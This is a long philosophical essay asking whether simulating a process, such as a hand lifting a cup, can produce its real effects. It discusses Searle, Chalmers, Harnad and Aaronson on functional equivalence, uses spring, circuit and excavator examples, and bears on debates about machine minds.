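# Can a Particle-Level Simulation Produce Real Physical Effects?

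## What is the argument, and what does it try to prove?

A computer simulation of a physical process calculates how that process would unfold. For example, a program can simulate a hand gripping and lifting a cup by calculating how hard the fingers press, how the handle sits against them, and how high the cup is after each hundredth of a second, but running the program doesn't move a real cup.

Some philosophers of mind and many computer scientists hold that a computer with the right program would have a mind. Critics answer that computing a mind does not produce one, just as computing a storm does not make anything wet. One reply is that a cup rises because particles push and pull on other particles, so a machine whose parts pushed and pulled in an equivalent way would raise the cup too. Proponents of this reply conclude that there would then be no difference between simulating a process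 and being a real case of it, but this depends almost entirely on what counts as "equivalent".

### Searle's fire and rainstorm

The philosopher John Searle gave the critics their standard examples in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). The paper attacks what he called "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. (He accepted "weak AI", the view that the computer is a useful tool for studying the mind.) His main argument was a thought experiment now called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His written answers pass for those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand them. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

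The storm example comes near the end of the paper, where Searle asks why so many people had believed otherwise. He writes that nobody supposes a simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn the neighbourhood down, or that a simulated rainstorm will drench us, and he asks why anyone would then suppose that a simulation of understanding understands. He adds that no one expects milk from a computer model of lactation, or sugar from a model of photosynthesis.

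These examples show that simulating a thing is not generally enough to produce it, so anyone who thinks minds are an exception needs to give a reason. They do not rule out such a reason, though people sometimes think they do. Searle's paper relies on the Chinese room for its proof and uses the storm to make a familiar belief look odd.

The examples rest on a distinction between simulation and duplication. On Searle's account, a computer can simulate something with only the right input, the right output and a program that turns one into the other, but a machine needs the causal powers of the original to duplicate it. He argued that a program cannot supply these powers because its formal structure can only produce the program's next stage when a machine runs it. Any further effect comes from the particular machine, and someone could always run the same program on another machine without that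 effect. As examples of unusual hardware, Searle mentioned water pipes and a computer Joseph Weizenbaum had described, built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Likewise, a cup-lifting program could run on a laptop or on toilet paper and stones, and if one of these devices happened to knock a cup into the air, the program would not be the reason.

Several critics thought that this made programs sound more ghostly than they are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports in *The Chinese Room Argument*, granted that a program lying on a shelf causes nothing, and pointed out that a running program is another matter. David Chalmers offered a parody: recipes are mere syntax, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. They are right that a running computer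 is a physical thing with physical effects. But the effects that a laptop has on a desk are a laptop's effects, such as warmth and a little fan noise, and the cup stays where it is. (Chalmers's cook, besides, has flour.)

The particle argument starts from a concession by Searle, who never claimed that only brains could think. He wrote, "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects", and allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. He compared this to asking whether something with a chemistry other than chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis, which is a question for experiment.

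### The reply in five steps

The *target* is the real process or object being simulated, here a hand lifting a cup. The *host machine* is the physical device that runs the simulation. A *simulation* is a process in a host machine whose states, suitably decoded, track the states of the target. For example, a number in the laptop's memory goes up as the cup would go up, and a person who knows the code can read off the height. *Instantiation* means being a real case of a kind of thing, as a storm over a town is a real case of a storm. Under these definitions, one process can both simulate and instantiate the same kind of thing, as when real waves in a laboratory tank simulate waves at sea.

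With those terms the reply goes like this:

1. The interactions of the particles involved fix what happens to the cup.
2. A machine could preserve functionally equivalent interactions.
3. The machine would therefore produce the same outcome, and the cup would rise.
4. Such a machine is a simulation.
5. So simulation and instantiation are equivalent.

Step 1 is ordinary physics. A hand lifts a cup only through what its particles do to the cup's particles, and a critic such as Searle has no reason to deny this. The problem begins with "functionally equivalent" in step 2, because two different things must follow from it for the argument to work.

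Step 3 requires the cup to rise. The cup is outside the machine and rises only if a force acts on it, so the interactions that the machine preserves must include the push of the fingers, at the right place and with the right strength. Step 4 requires much less, because a machine counts as a simulation if its states track those of the target. A laptop's memory could, in principle, change in perfect correspondence with every particle of the hand without the laptop exerting any force on the cup. If "functionally equivalent" means having a matching pattern of changes, the laptop qualifies, so step 4 is true of it but step 3 is false. If the phrase means exerting the same forces on the surroundings, step 3 is true, but it is unclear why anyone should call the machine a simulation rather than an artificial hand.

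dfranke's undated forum post *We are not living in a simulation* uses a small example to argue that even a perfect simulator need not have the physical effects of the system it simulates. The post defines a simulator as a physical device that helps an observer work out the states and behaviour of a hypothetical system, and a perfect simulator as one that correctly answers every question about any point in that system. The example is a universe containing only two Jupiter-sized spheres, orbiting each other under Newton's law of gravity. The equations for two bodies have an exact solution, so an ordinary PC can answer questions about this universe to as many decimal places as fit in its memory. The PC still exerts no more gravity than it did when it was switched off. To pull on its surroundings as the spheres would, it would have to contain two enormous spheres. dfranke concedes that such a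 device would still meet the definition of a simulator, but says people would ordinarily call it the real thing.

One commenter on that post explained the distinction by imagining a future surgeon replacing a piece of a brain. The inside of the new piece only has to carry out the same computation as the old one, but where the piece meets nerves and blood, it also has to affect them the same way the original did.

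None of this refutes the argument yet, because its defender can describe a machine that satisfies both demands at once. Suppose a computer tracks every particle of the hand and also drives a mechanical arm that presses on the cup exactly as the hand would. That machine simulates the hand, and the cup rises. So there may be a reading on which the first four steps are all true together. We still need to test whether that reading also supports step 5.

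### A weaker and a stronger conclusion

The argument could be taken to prove either of two conclusions. The weaker one is that some machine that simulates the hand has the same effects on the cup as the hand does. The stronger one is that every faithful simulation of a process is a real case of that process. Step 5, read naturally, makes the stronger claim, but steps 1 to 4 describe only one kind of machine. A defender of the stronger claim would have to account for the laptop, which simulates the hand but doesn't lift the cup.

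Responding that the laptop's simulation is not faithful, because it leaves out the push, would make the stronger conclusion true by definition, since "faithful" would then mean "having the same effects as the original". The conclusion would also no longer answer the critics, who were objecting to exactly the kind of program that the laptop runs.

Searle had already answered a version of this argument. Some of his audiences told him that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal processes thinking requires, and that this would be artificial intelligence. He replied that he had no objection, except that this trivialised strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. He was attacking the thesis that mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements. So his paper is consistent with the weaker conclusion about the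 cup and contradicts only the stronger one.

However, Liz Gutiérrez (2009) raises a good objection to Searle's distinction between simulating and duplicating a mind. *Simulando a Searle* argues that the distinction relies on an ambiguity between causes and causal powers. If duplicating a mind means reproducing the brain's causal *powers*, then it is a tautology that only a duplicate can produce a mind, because anything that produces an effect has the power to produce it. If it means reproducing the brain's actual *causes*, the requirement is implausible, because very different causes often have the same effect.

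A hand can lift a cup, and so can a crane or a rising flood. This supports the weaker conclusion, but it also makes preserving the interactions of every particle in a hand seem unnecessary, since a hook would do. I think the defender's best answer is that everyone knows which effect matters with a cup, while nobody agrees on which features of the brain matter for a mind. A machine that preserved all of the interactions would preserve the important ones, whichever they turned out to be.

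Liz Gutiérrez goes further and holds that we draw the distinction between the merely simulated and the authentic from within our own beliefs and theories, and that nothing is a simulation in itself. She may be right about the label, since a tank of water counts as a model of the sea only if someone uses it as one. That makes step 4 easy to satisfy. But her view doesn't support step 3, because whether the cup leaves the desk doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

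Lifting is also an unusually easy case for step 5. If the mechanical arm raises the cup, the lifting is real, because lifting a cup only requires making it go up in the right way. Likewise, a machine that hauls soil really hauls it, whatever the machine was built to imitate. But it doesn't follow that the arm is a hand. Producing the same effect is enough to make something a real instance of some kinds of thing, but not of others.

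### Where minds come in

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not its material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to doorstops: an object is a doorstop because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, for example, might be whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature wince and pull away, so a creature without nerves like ours could feel it. *Computational functionalism* is the narrower view that performing the right computation is enough for a mind or for consciousness.

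A person can accept the broad view, functionalism, and reject the narrow one, computational functionalism. For example, a functionalist might think that the causal role of pain includes releasing certain hormones into the blood, which a computation does not do. The two conclusions of the cup argument correspond to this difference. If every faithful simulation were a real case of its target, computational functionalism would follow for any mind that a computer could faithfully simulate, without the need for a theory of what minds are. If only some machines have the same effects as the original, it follows at most that a mind might not need a biological body. Searle had a separate reply about simulated brains, and philosophers were still disputing the matter in 2025 and 2026.

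### Two other arguments with the same name

The phrase "simulation argument" usually refers to philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, which is different from the cup argument. Bostrom's argument relies on substrate-independence, the premise that mental states can arise in many different physical materials. In the passage that dfranke quotes, Bostrom needs only a modest version: a computer would have experiences if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of single synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He notes that the premise is somewhat controversial and takes it as given. If the stronger form of the cup argument worked, it would be one way to justify that premise. Bostrom's argument doesn't require simulated people to move anything outside the computer, so it avoids the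 problem of the cup on the desk.

A third argument starts from the computability of physics. In 2014, the blog Conscious Entities discussed a version by Mark O'Brien. O'Brien assumes that naturalism is true, which the blog glosses roughly as the view that the world ultimately consists of physical processes. He also assumes that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. Brains are physical, so a computer could simulate one, and O'Brien concludes that a computer could be conscious. He grants that simulated rain is not wet, but suggests that consciousness may be more like an abstract thing, which a computer can produce outright, than like water.

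The Conscious Entities post objects that a simulation reproduces only the relevant aspects of its target, and that nobody knows which aspects are relevant to consciousness. O'Brien answered in the comments that his imagined simulation makes no simplifying assumptions and represents every feature. That addresses the worry about leaving something out, but it helps less with the worry about the rain, because a complete simulation of a storm would represent the wetness of every drop without making anyone wet. A commenter on dfranke's post argued more bluntly that a general-purpose computer can produce every phenomenon that a brain can, since brains are physical and physics seems computable. The reply was that a PC can reason about Jupiter's gravity but cannot cause it. If physics is computable, the right program will calculate the cup's height correctly at every moment, but the cup argument requires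 a machine that lifts the cup.

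## What does "functionally equivalent" mean?

People use "functionally equivalent" for several different relations, and the second step of the cup argument sounds plausible partly because it leaves open which one is meant. In *What Is Functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block (2007) distinguishes three doctrines called functionalism and notes that each has at least one notion of functional equivalence. Two systems can be equivalent because they give the same answers, go through the same steps, or exert the same forces. A weight on a spring is enough to show how these differ.

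### A spring, a circuit and two numbers

A 0.3 kg block sits on a very smooth table, and a spring with a stiffness of 30 newtons per metre joins it to the wall. Holding the block 10 cm from its resting place takes a force of 3 newtons, roughly the weight of an empty mug. When you let go, the spring pulls the block back, the block overshoots, and it keeps swinging to and fro. Newton's law for this motion is

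mx'' + kx = 0

where x is the distance from the resting place, x'' is the acceleration, m is the mass and k is the stiffness. The block oscillates at √(k/m) = √(30/0.3) = 10 radians per second, which is one complete swing every 0.63 seconds.

Now connect a coil of wire with an inductance of 0.3 henries to a charged capacitor of 1/30 of a farad. (A capacitor stores electric charge, and inductance measures how strongly a coil opposes changes in current.) The charge q drains out through the coil, the coil keeps the current going after the capacitor is empty, and the capacitor fills up again the other way round. If we ignore electrical resistance, the equation is

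Lq'' + q/C = 0

and the rate is 1/√(LC), which is again 10 radians per second. The inductance L has taken the place of the mass, and 1/C has taken the place of the stiffness. If the capacitor starts with 0.1 coulombs, its voltage peaks at 3 volts, just as the spring's pull peaks at 3 newtons. Even the stored energy agrees, at 0.15 joules each.

The third system is a laptop that stores the block's position and velocity as two numbers and recalculates both for every simulated hundredth of a second. Starting from 0.1 and 0, the first step gives 0.0995 and −0.0998. If the program runs in real time, these numbers also oscillate at 10 radians per second.

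The block knocks a cup in its path along the table, but the circuit and the laptop don't move a cup beside them, however long their oscillations continue.

David P. Reichert (2026), in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, makes a related point with a spring and a pendulum. Both approximately obey the same equation, so a single number in a computer can represent either the spring's stretch or the pendulum's angle. He sees no way to decide which of them the computer is "really" simulating.

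### Same answers, same steps, same push

Imagine three sealed boxes with identical keypads. You type in how far to pull the block and how long to wait, and a display shows where the block will be. The first box contains a real block and spring, with a camera. The second contains the laptop program, which steps through the motion a hundredth of a second at a time. The third evaluates the formula x = x₀ cos(10t), where x₀ is the starting distance, only at the time you entered. All three displays show the same digits. The boxes therefore have *input–output equivalence*, which means they give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside.

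*Structural equivalence* is more demanding. The states of one system must map onto those of the other so that their changes over time correspond. The second box is structurally equivalent to the spring because its memory holds the block's successive positions in turn. Nothing in the third box corresponds to the block's intermediate positions. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, gives a starker example with two machines. One outputs 0 for every number. The other exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Their outputs are identical, but nearly everything the second machine does has no obvious counterpart in the first.

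A substitute has *boundary equivalence* if it exerts the same forces on its surroundings as the original and exchanges the same energy and matter with them, at the same times. None of the three boxes has it, including the first, because its block is shut inside. A motor could have it if it pressed on the cup exactly as hard as the block would have and gave way by the same amount when the cup pressed back.

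A substitute can also affect its surroundings in the right way without matching the original's internal processes. Suppose the original block is hollow and contains a running watch. Except for the faint ticking, a solid block of the same shape and weight would push the cup in the same way, but nothing inside it would keep time. Someone who cares about the watch, as philosophers of mind care about what happens inside a head, will also want structural equivalence.

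Boundary equivalence is like input–output equivalence without the code. A push is a physical effect however anyone interprets it, while digits on a display count as a position because people have agreed to read them that way. Block's examples show that a functional definition can include physical requirements. He suggests that "carburettor" is a functional term for whatever mixes petrol and air and sends the mixture to the ignition chamber. As with a doorstop, the material doesn't matter, but a program that calculates mixtures without handling any petrol doesn't meet the definition. Likewise, the inner states of Block's imaginary Coke machine can have any nature, provided that the machine takes real coins and gives out real Coke. If "functionally equivalent" is used in the sense that applies to carburettors, a functionally equivalent machine would lift the cup.

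Functional equivalence also depends on which boundary we mean. *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (Harnad, 1994) describes a virtual forest fire that uses transducers, devices that turn signals into physical effects or the reverse, to give a visitor the sight, heat, sound and smell of burning. The virtual fire might match a real one at the boundary of the visitor's senses, but it does not match one at the edge of the wood, because it cannot spread to the next tree.

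### The decoding condition

An equation makes precise what it is for changes to "correspond":

d(M(y)) = T(d(y))

Here y is a state of the machine, M advances the machine by one step, and T advances the target by the matching amount of time. The decoder d turns a machine state into a target state. On the left side, you run the machine for one step and then decode the result. On the right side, you decode the machine's present state and then work out what the real target would do from there. The machine tracks the target if the two results are the same for every y.

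For the circuit, let d map coulombs to metres and amperes to metres per second. The circuit starts with 0.1 coulombs and no current. A hundredth of a second later it has 0.0995 coulombs and a current of −0.0998 amperes, which decodes to a block 9.95 cm out and moving inwards at about 10 cm per second. Decoding the starting state instead gives a block at rest 10 cm out. A real block released there would also be 9.95 cm out a hundredth of a second later, moving inwards at the same speed. So the condition holds here, as it does for any other starting charge and current.

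A program can contain the right equation and still fail this test. The crudest way to simulate a spring is to treat the velocity and acceleration as constant during each hundredth of a second. With these figures, the simulated block's energy grows by 1% at every step and almost doubles after one swing. Better methods avoid this, but a computer that rounds its numbers will still satisfy the condition only approximately. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) argues that such small errors should not matter for simulated minds, because brains are noisy and a mental process that depended on the tenth decimal place would not work reliably in a brain either.

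If something outside acts on the target, we need a code for inputs too. If someone briefly pushes the block with a force of 1 newton, switching a 1-volt source into the circuit for the same length of time has the matching effect. But the condition still doesn't cover what either system does to its surroundings, so the circuit can satisfy it perfectly without moving the cup.

### How deep should the match go?

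The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence in theories of thinking. Weak equivalence is a match in input–output performance only, according to *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a message in a University of Southampton course archive. Strong equivalence requires the programs to match, including their internal states, though the hardware may differ. The stepping program and the cosine formula are only weakly equivalent.

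Timing can reveal this difference. The stepping program needs ten times as many steps to predict ten seconds of motion as to predict one, but the cosine formula takes about as long for either. This test works because we know how laptops carry out their steps, and we know much less about how people carry out theirs. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that researchers cannot use the usual evidence to choose between rival computational models of the mind unless the types of state in a model correlate with types of brain state. If so, establishing strong equivalence also requires studying the brain.

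Harnad's levels go further down, and they include the body. He starts from Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person by exchanging written messages. At the level he calls T2, a machine is indistinguishable from a person as a pen pal, even over a lifetime. At T3, it is a robot that can also do everything a person can do with the objects around it. At T4, it also matches the person internally, down to every neuron and neurotransmitter, though the neurons may be synthetic. In another paper on Turing, Harnad adds a lower level, t1, for toy fragments of human ability, and a higher one, T5, for a machine that no observation could distinguish from a person.

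T2 is input–output equivalence in writing, which a machine could reach without being able to touch a cup. A T3 robot has to be able to pick the cup up, which requires some boundary equivalence, though not all of it, since the robot might run on batteries and never breathe. Harnad bets that T3 is close enough for a mind. He admits that if the robot also had to feed itself and reproduce among living things, it might need to match them molecule for molecule.

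Harnad also distinguishes formal equivalence from functional equivalence in the world. He accepts that a computer could in principle be formally equivalent to any physical system, or at least approximate it as closely as we like. At a robotics meeting, Chris Langton asked him to imagine a simulation of the whole history of life, from the primal soup to their conversation. If it captured every property Harnad could name, Langton asked, how could he say that it wasn't alive? Harnad agreed such a simulation was possible in principle but denied that anything in it would be alive, because its symbols would only be interpretable as living things.

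Chalmers gives the most careful version of structural equivalence. He defines the *causal topology* of a system as the pattern of interaction among its parts, leaving out what the parts consist of and how the connections between them work. An engineer who replaces a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one preserves its causal topology, provided that the same things still depend on each other in the same way. (An *organisational invariant* is a property that any two systems with the same causal topology must share, and Chalmers does not claim that most physical properties are like this.)

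He introduced the *combinatorial-state automaton* to make causal topology precise. It is an abstract machine whose state is a list of values, with a rule for each item that gives its next value from the current list and any input. A physical system implements the automaton if it meets the decoding condition, each state reliably causes the next, and each item on the list corresponds to a separate physical region.

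The spring's state is a list of two items, the stretch of the spring and the velocity of the block, and each changes the other. In the circuit, the charge on the capacitor and the current in the coil depend on each other in the same way. Chalmers's basic automaton allows each item only finitely many values, but he notes that the account extends to continuous quantities. On his view, the laptop, with its two memory cells, shares the pattern too. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, disagrees about thinking, the case that matters most to both of them. He holds that computation can simulate the causal structure of thinking but cannot implement it.

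### Can a rock simulate a spring?

The decoding condition doesn't restrict which decoders are allowed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of freedom in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he offered a proof that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which.

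Chalmers goes through Putnam's proof, which uses the example of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps changing it. We can therefore define a state "a" that covers every condition the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and a state "b" that covers every condition it is in during the other three. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, the same sequence as the automaton.

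A decoder for the block on a spring is no harder to make. It can be a logbook that lists the exact condition of a rock every hundredth of a second for the length of one swing, along with the position and velocity the block would have at each moment. After any hundredth of a second, the entry for the rock's new condition gives the same position and velocity that a real block would reach if it started from the previous entry and moved for the same time. The website Reducing Suffering uses a similar example, in which five drifting gas molecules become a small computer because someone assigns a meaning to each molecule's location at each moment.

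According to Chalmers, Searle similarly claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall of his room implements the word processor WordStar. If any decoder is allowed, structural equivalence is such a weak condition that even the cup could count as a simulation of the hand that is supposed to lift it.

### What if something else had happened?

Chalmers replies that the logbook records only what the rock happened to do, while a simulation must also get right what would have happened under other conditions. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have been in a condition that the logbook doesn't list. If someone had pulled the block out 20 cm instead of 10, the spring would have swung twice as far, but nothing in the rock corresponds to that. In the circuit, a cloud would have little effect, and we can represent the longer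 pull by putting twice as much charge on the capacitor.

Chalmers then shows how to avoid his own objection. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where you set it. He proves that such a system implements every finite automaton that takes no input. For the spring, the dial gives the size of the swing, the clock gives the time, and the decoder uses the cosine formula to calculate the position. The decoding condition then holds for every state of the clock and dial, including those that never occur. This is more reasonable than it seems, because there is little to describe about an undisturbed spring except the size of its swing and how far through the swing it is.

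The trick stops working when someone taps the block. A real spring responds, and so does the circuit if we apply a matching voltage, but the clock and dial carry on as before. Chalmers also solves this problem, by having the device record every tap so that the decoder can calculate where the block would be. With a dial and this *input memory*, any system with the right outputs implements every automaton that has the same input–output behaviour. Putnam had already concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only behaving in certain ways. In Chalmers's version, two people who behave alike would have the same mental life if each carried a video camera and a dial.

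This is why Chalmers requires separate parts. In the circuit, we can change the charge on the capacitor without changing the current, and the circuit then behaves as the spring system would if we changed the spring's stretch without changing the velocity. In the tap recorder, no region corresponds to the stretch by itself. Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values. An implementation has to produce the right next state for every one of the automaton's 10^1000 possible states, and an ordinary wall has no realistic chance of doing that.

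One kind of cheat still meets this requirement. Every part of the device could store the complete previous state of all the parts, which would give a decoder enough information to assign any values. But a device with three parts would triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps. A two-part imitation of the spring would grow more than 10^30-fold in its first simulated second. Chalmers concludes that no physically realistic system works this way. He still thinks such devices should not count as implementations, and he leaves open what further rule would exclude them. He also suspects that his demand for separate regions is too strict, because ordinary computers with virtual memory move an item's value from place to place.

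Reducing Suffering quotes a different objection from Mark Bishop. Suppose a program contains instructions for handling taps, and on one particular run nobody taps the block. We could delete those instructions beforehand and the run would go almost exactly as before. This is not much of a problem for a simulated spring, since we can say the shorter program simulates a spring that nobody touches. But if consciousness depended on running the right program, deleting instructions the computer was never going to use could change or remove an experience, and it is hard to see how. Chalmers mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin and says it needs separate treatment.

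His reply also allows more than one decoder for a genuine simulation. We could read 0.1 coulombs in the circuit as 10 cm of stretch, as 1 cm, or as 10 cm of compression, and the decoding condition would hold each time. If we also fix the input code, so that a 1-volt pulse stands for a 1-newton push in a given direction, only one of these readings gives the right response. Even then, the circuit might be simulating a suitable pendulum instead. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations, but says that each implementation is still an objective fact about the system. Some critics of machine consciousness think this gives the observer too large a role.

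### Who is doing the work?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), looks instead at how much computation the decoding takes. Suppose someone says that a waterfall plays chess if we interpret the water correctly. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, an equally good program could ignore it and use about as much time and memory. If he is right, the interpretation computes the moves and the waterfall is unnecessary.

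He bases his test on how complexity theorists treat trivial translations between problems. A claim that two computations are equivalent means something only if a device too weak to solve either problem by itself could translate between them. The circuit does well on this test, because its decoder only has to replace "coulombs" with "metres". The clock and dial do badly, because their decoder has to calculate cosines, which amounts to solving the spring problem. For the rock, somebody had to work out the block's whole motion before writing it in the logbook.

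This explains what is wrong with the logbook better than an appeal to clouds does. But Aaronson's claim about the waterfall is a conjecture, and it doesn't settle how weak a decoder has to be. If the decoder is allowed to compute cosines, the clock again counts as functionally equivalent. Very short runs are another difficulty, since anyone can write down the moves of a single chess game in advance.

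A system can also seem to remain a simulation when decoding it takes a lot of computation. Some encryption schemes let a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose a laptop simulates the spring this way and someone destroys the only key. Recovering the block's position may now take far more computation than simulating the spring from scratch, but the laptop is still running the same calculation. If it was a simulation before, it is odd to say that it has stopped being one. Aaronson's test may show whether a system is useful as a simulation, which is slightly different from whether the pattern is there.

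Reducing Suffering prefers a sliding scale, on which an interpretation counts for less the more information it takes to specify. This scale penalises the logbook, which needs a separate entry for each hundredth of a second. It is less effective against a short decoder that ignores the rock and simulates the spring itself. The site acknowledges that the scale also favours very simple computations, because these are easy to find in almost anything.

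These difficulties don't affect boundary equivalence, because it involves no decoder. A force gauge can measure whether a substitute pushes the cup with 3 newtons at the right moment. The rock fails that test under every interpretation, and so does the circuit, even though it passes all of Chalmers's and Aaronson's tests.

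## What must a machine do to lift a real cup?

A cup with a mass of 0.3 kg weighs 0.3 × 9.81 = 2.94 newtons, so any machine has to push it upwards with slightly more force than that to lift it off the desk. To raise it by 0.2 m, the machine also has to supply 2.94 × 0.2 = 0.59 joules of energy.

The force changes a little during the lift. Suppose the cup speeds up steadily for half a second, then slows down steadily for another half second and stops 20 cm higher. The push has to be 3.18 newtons while the cup speeds up and 2.70 newtons while it slows down, though the total work is still 0.59 joules.

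The push also has to reach the cup. If two robot fingers press on opposite sides and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger has to squeeze with about 3.2 newtons or the cup slips out. The cup presses down on the machine as hard as the machine presses up on it, and the machine has to pass this force to the desk or the floor. A 1 kg robot whose feet reach 10 cm from its centre would fall over holding the cup half a metre out, even if its arm weighed nothing.

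Finally, the push has to come at the right time. A dropped cup falls 5 cm in the first tenth of a second, so a machine that reacts later than that has to reach further down to catch it. Simulations have no such deadline. Harnad's *A Turing Robot Is Not a Turing Machine (Reply to Bernard Baars)* (2018) points out that a computer can simulate many simultaneous processes by working through them one after another, in virtual time instead of real time. A program that takes an hour to calculate one second of a hand's movement may be perfectly accurate, but it is too slow to control a real hand catching a cup.

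### Where the laptop's energy goes

The laptop uses more than enough energy to lift the cup. One lift takes 0.59 joules, and a laptop that draws 30 watts uses that much every fiftieth of a second, or enough for more than 180,000 lifts in an hour. But nearly all of this energy leaves as heat. The heat makes the molecules of the case and the surrounding air move faster in every direction, so they don't push the cup upwards more than any other way.

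An engine can turn heat into work. If the laptop's case is at 40°C and the room is at 20°C, an ideal engine could turn about 6% of the laptop's heat into work. That is 1.9 watts, enough to raise the cup three times a second. But the engine would run equally well if the laptop used the same power to play a film, so the cup's rise would not depend on the simulated hand.

Hauling soil takes more energy, but the physics is the same. Raising 20 tonnes by 5 m takes 20,000 × 9.81 × 5 = 981,000 joules, which the laptop would use in about nine hours. An excavator delivers the energy much faster. If it moves the soil one tonne at a time and each bucketload takes five seconds to rise, it needs about 10 kilowatts for the soil alone, and more to break the ground and raise its own arm.

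### Two excavators

*Simulate Earth Moving with Autonomous Excavator in Construction Site*, a worked example from the engineering-software company MathWorks, describes a program in which an excavator digs a hole and puts the soil in a dump truck. Four simulated laser scanners survey the site. A planner finds a path for the arm that avoids obstacles, and a controller calculates how far to extend the pistons that move the arm. A physics model then calculates how the arm moves and outputs the positions of its joints and the forces on them. The excavator repeatedly digs, swings to the truck, empties its bucket and swings back. The truck stays parked because its speed is set to zero.

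A program that simulates pistons and forces moves no real soil. As Harnad puts it, "You can't fly to Chicago on a simulated airplane". Adding a simulated motor to a simulated hand would not help it lift a real cup either, because the motor's push would be one more number in memory.

The second excavator is real. The research institute SRI bolted computers, sensors and electric motors onto an ordinary diesel excavator, according to *Kit Turns Humble Machine into Smooth Excavator*, an article from the mechanical engineers' society ASME. The motors move the levers and pedals as a driver would. People can operate the excavator with a joystick or a virtual-reality headset, or leave it to run automatically, and SRI tested the headset from about 20 miles away. Project engineer Reuben Brewer said, "We don't touch the hydraulics at all". The diesel engine still powers the digging, and the electronics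 run off the excavator's battery.

If engineers adapted the planner in the MathWorks program to control SRI's excavator, much of the calculation could stay the same, but a real bucket would go into the ground and come up full of soil. They would also need real sensors, because the MathWorks program gets the truck's location directly from the simulated scene. Without a way to find the truck, a real excavator would soon drop soil beside it.

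### What transducers add

Sensors and motors are transducers, like the devices that produced the heat and smell of Harnad's virtual forest fire. A motor turns electrical energy into a push in a particular direction, which a warm laptop does not do.

A motor usually needs its own supply of energy as well. An output pin on a small control chip might provide 3.3 volts and 10 milliamperes, or 0.033 watts. With a perfect motor and suitable gears, that would take 18 seconds to lift the cup the full 20 cm. Engineers therefore normally use the pin to switch on a larger current from a battery. SRI's excavator has two such stages of control. A signal controls an electric motor, which moves the lever that controls the hydraulics.

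A transducer also gives the computer's code a fixed physical effect. An engineer can connect the output to a motor so that the hardware decodes a stored "3" as a push of 3 newtons. The cup then gets that push even if someone reads the number as 3 metres or the third of the month.

### Does the simulation lift the cup, or does the motor?

A laptop could simulate a hand in detail and use the forces it calculates for the fingertips to set the current in a real motor that lifts a cup. The motor's battery supplies the energy, while the simulation determines when the motor pushes and how hard. If you disconnect the motor, the calculation can continue unchanged, but the cup stays on the desk. If the motor stays connected but the simulated muscles pull half as hard, the motor pushes with only about 1.5 newtons, which is too little to lift the cup.

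The simulation does affect the cup, but much simpler things could have the same effect. A recording of the motor currents from an earlier lift would raise the cup without simulating anything. The recording would fail if someone first poured in 200 g of coffee, because the cup would then weigh 4.9 newtons. A force sensor and a few lines of control code would solve that problem without simulated muscles.

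Whether the simulation lifts the cup depends partly on what we count as the host machine. If the host is only the laptop, the simulation ends at the laptop's output, and the motor is a separate thing that it controls. If the host includes the motor, the motor's movement is part of the simulation, since it tracks the movement of the hand. The simulation then does lift the cup, and the first four steps of the cup argument are true of this machine. But the motor really pushes the cup, and the rest of the simulation would lift nothing without it, so this machine doesn't support the claim that every faithful simulation of a hand lifts cups. Likewise, a weather program could drench a street only if it were connected to something like pumps and sprinklers.

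*Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (Harnad, 1990) argues that a "symbol cruncher", a device that only manipulates symbols, can neither fly nor heat. Harnad accepts that computers have transducers but considers this irrelevant, because planes and furnaces are not usefully described as symbol crunchers with transducers attached. He is right about SRI's excavator, where "transducers" would have to cover the engine, the hydraulics, the arm and the tracks. His objection is less convincing for a small robot arm, which "a computer with motors and sensors" describes fairly well. In either case, the computer needs the rest of the machine to lift anything.

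Searle made a similar point against the "robot reply" to his Chinese room argument, which proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. He observed that people who make this reply tacitly concede that thinking is more than symbol manipulation, because they add causal relations with the outside world. Likewise, someone who adds a motor to the simulated hand concedes that lifting a cup takes more than symbol manipulation.

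### "I can lift a rock"

In an online forum, one person claimed that human beings are almost certainly Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. He wrote that to refute this, someone would have to find an operation that a person can perform and a Turing machine can't. Another commenter answered, "I can lift a rock, a Turing machine can't." A third thought this sounded like a parody of bad arguments against computers having minds, and suggested replying, "All you can do is send signals down your spinal column."

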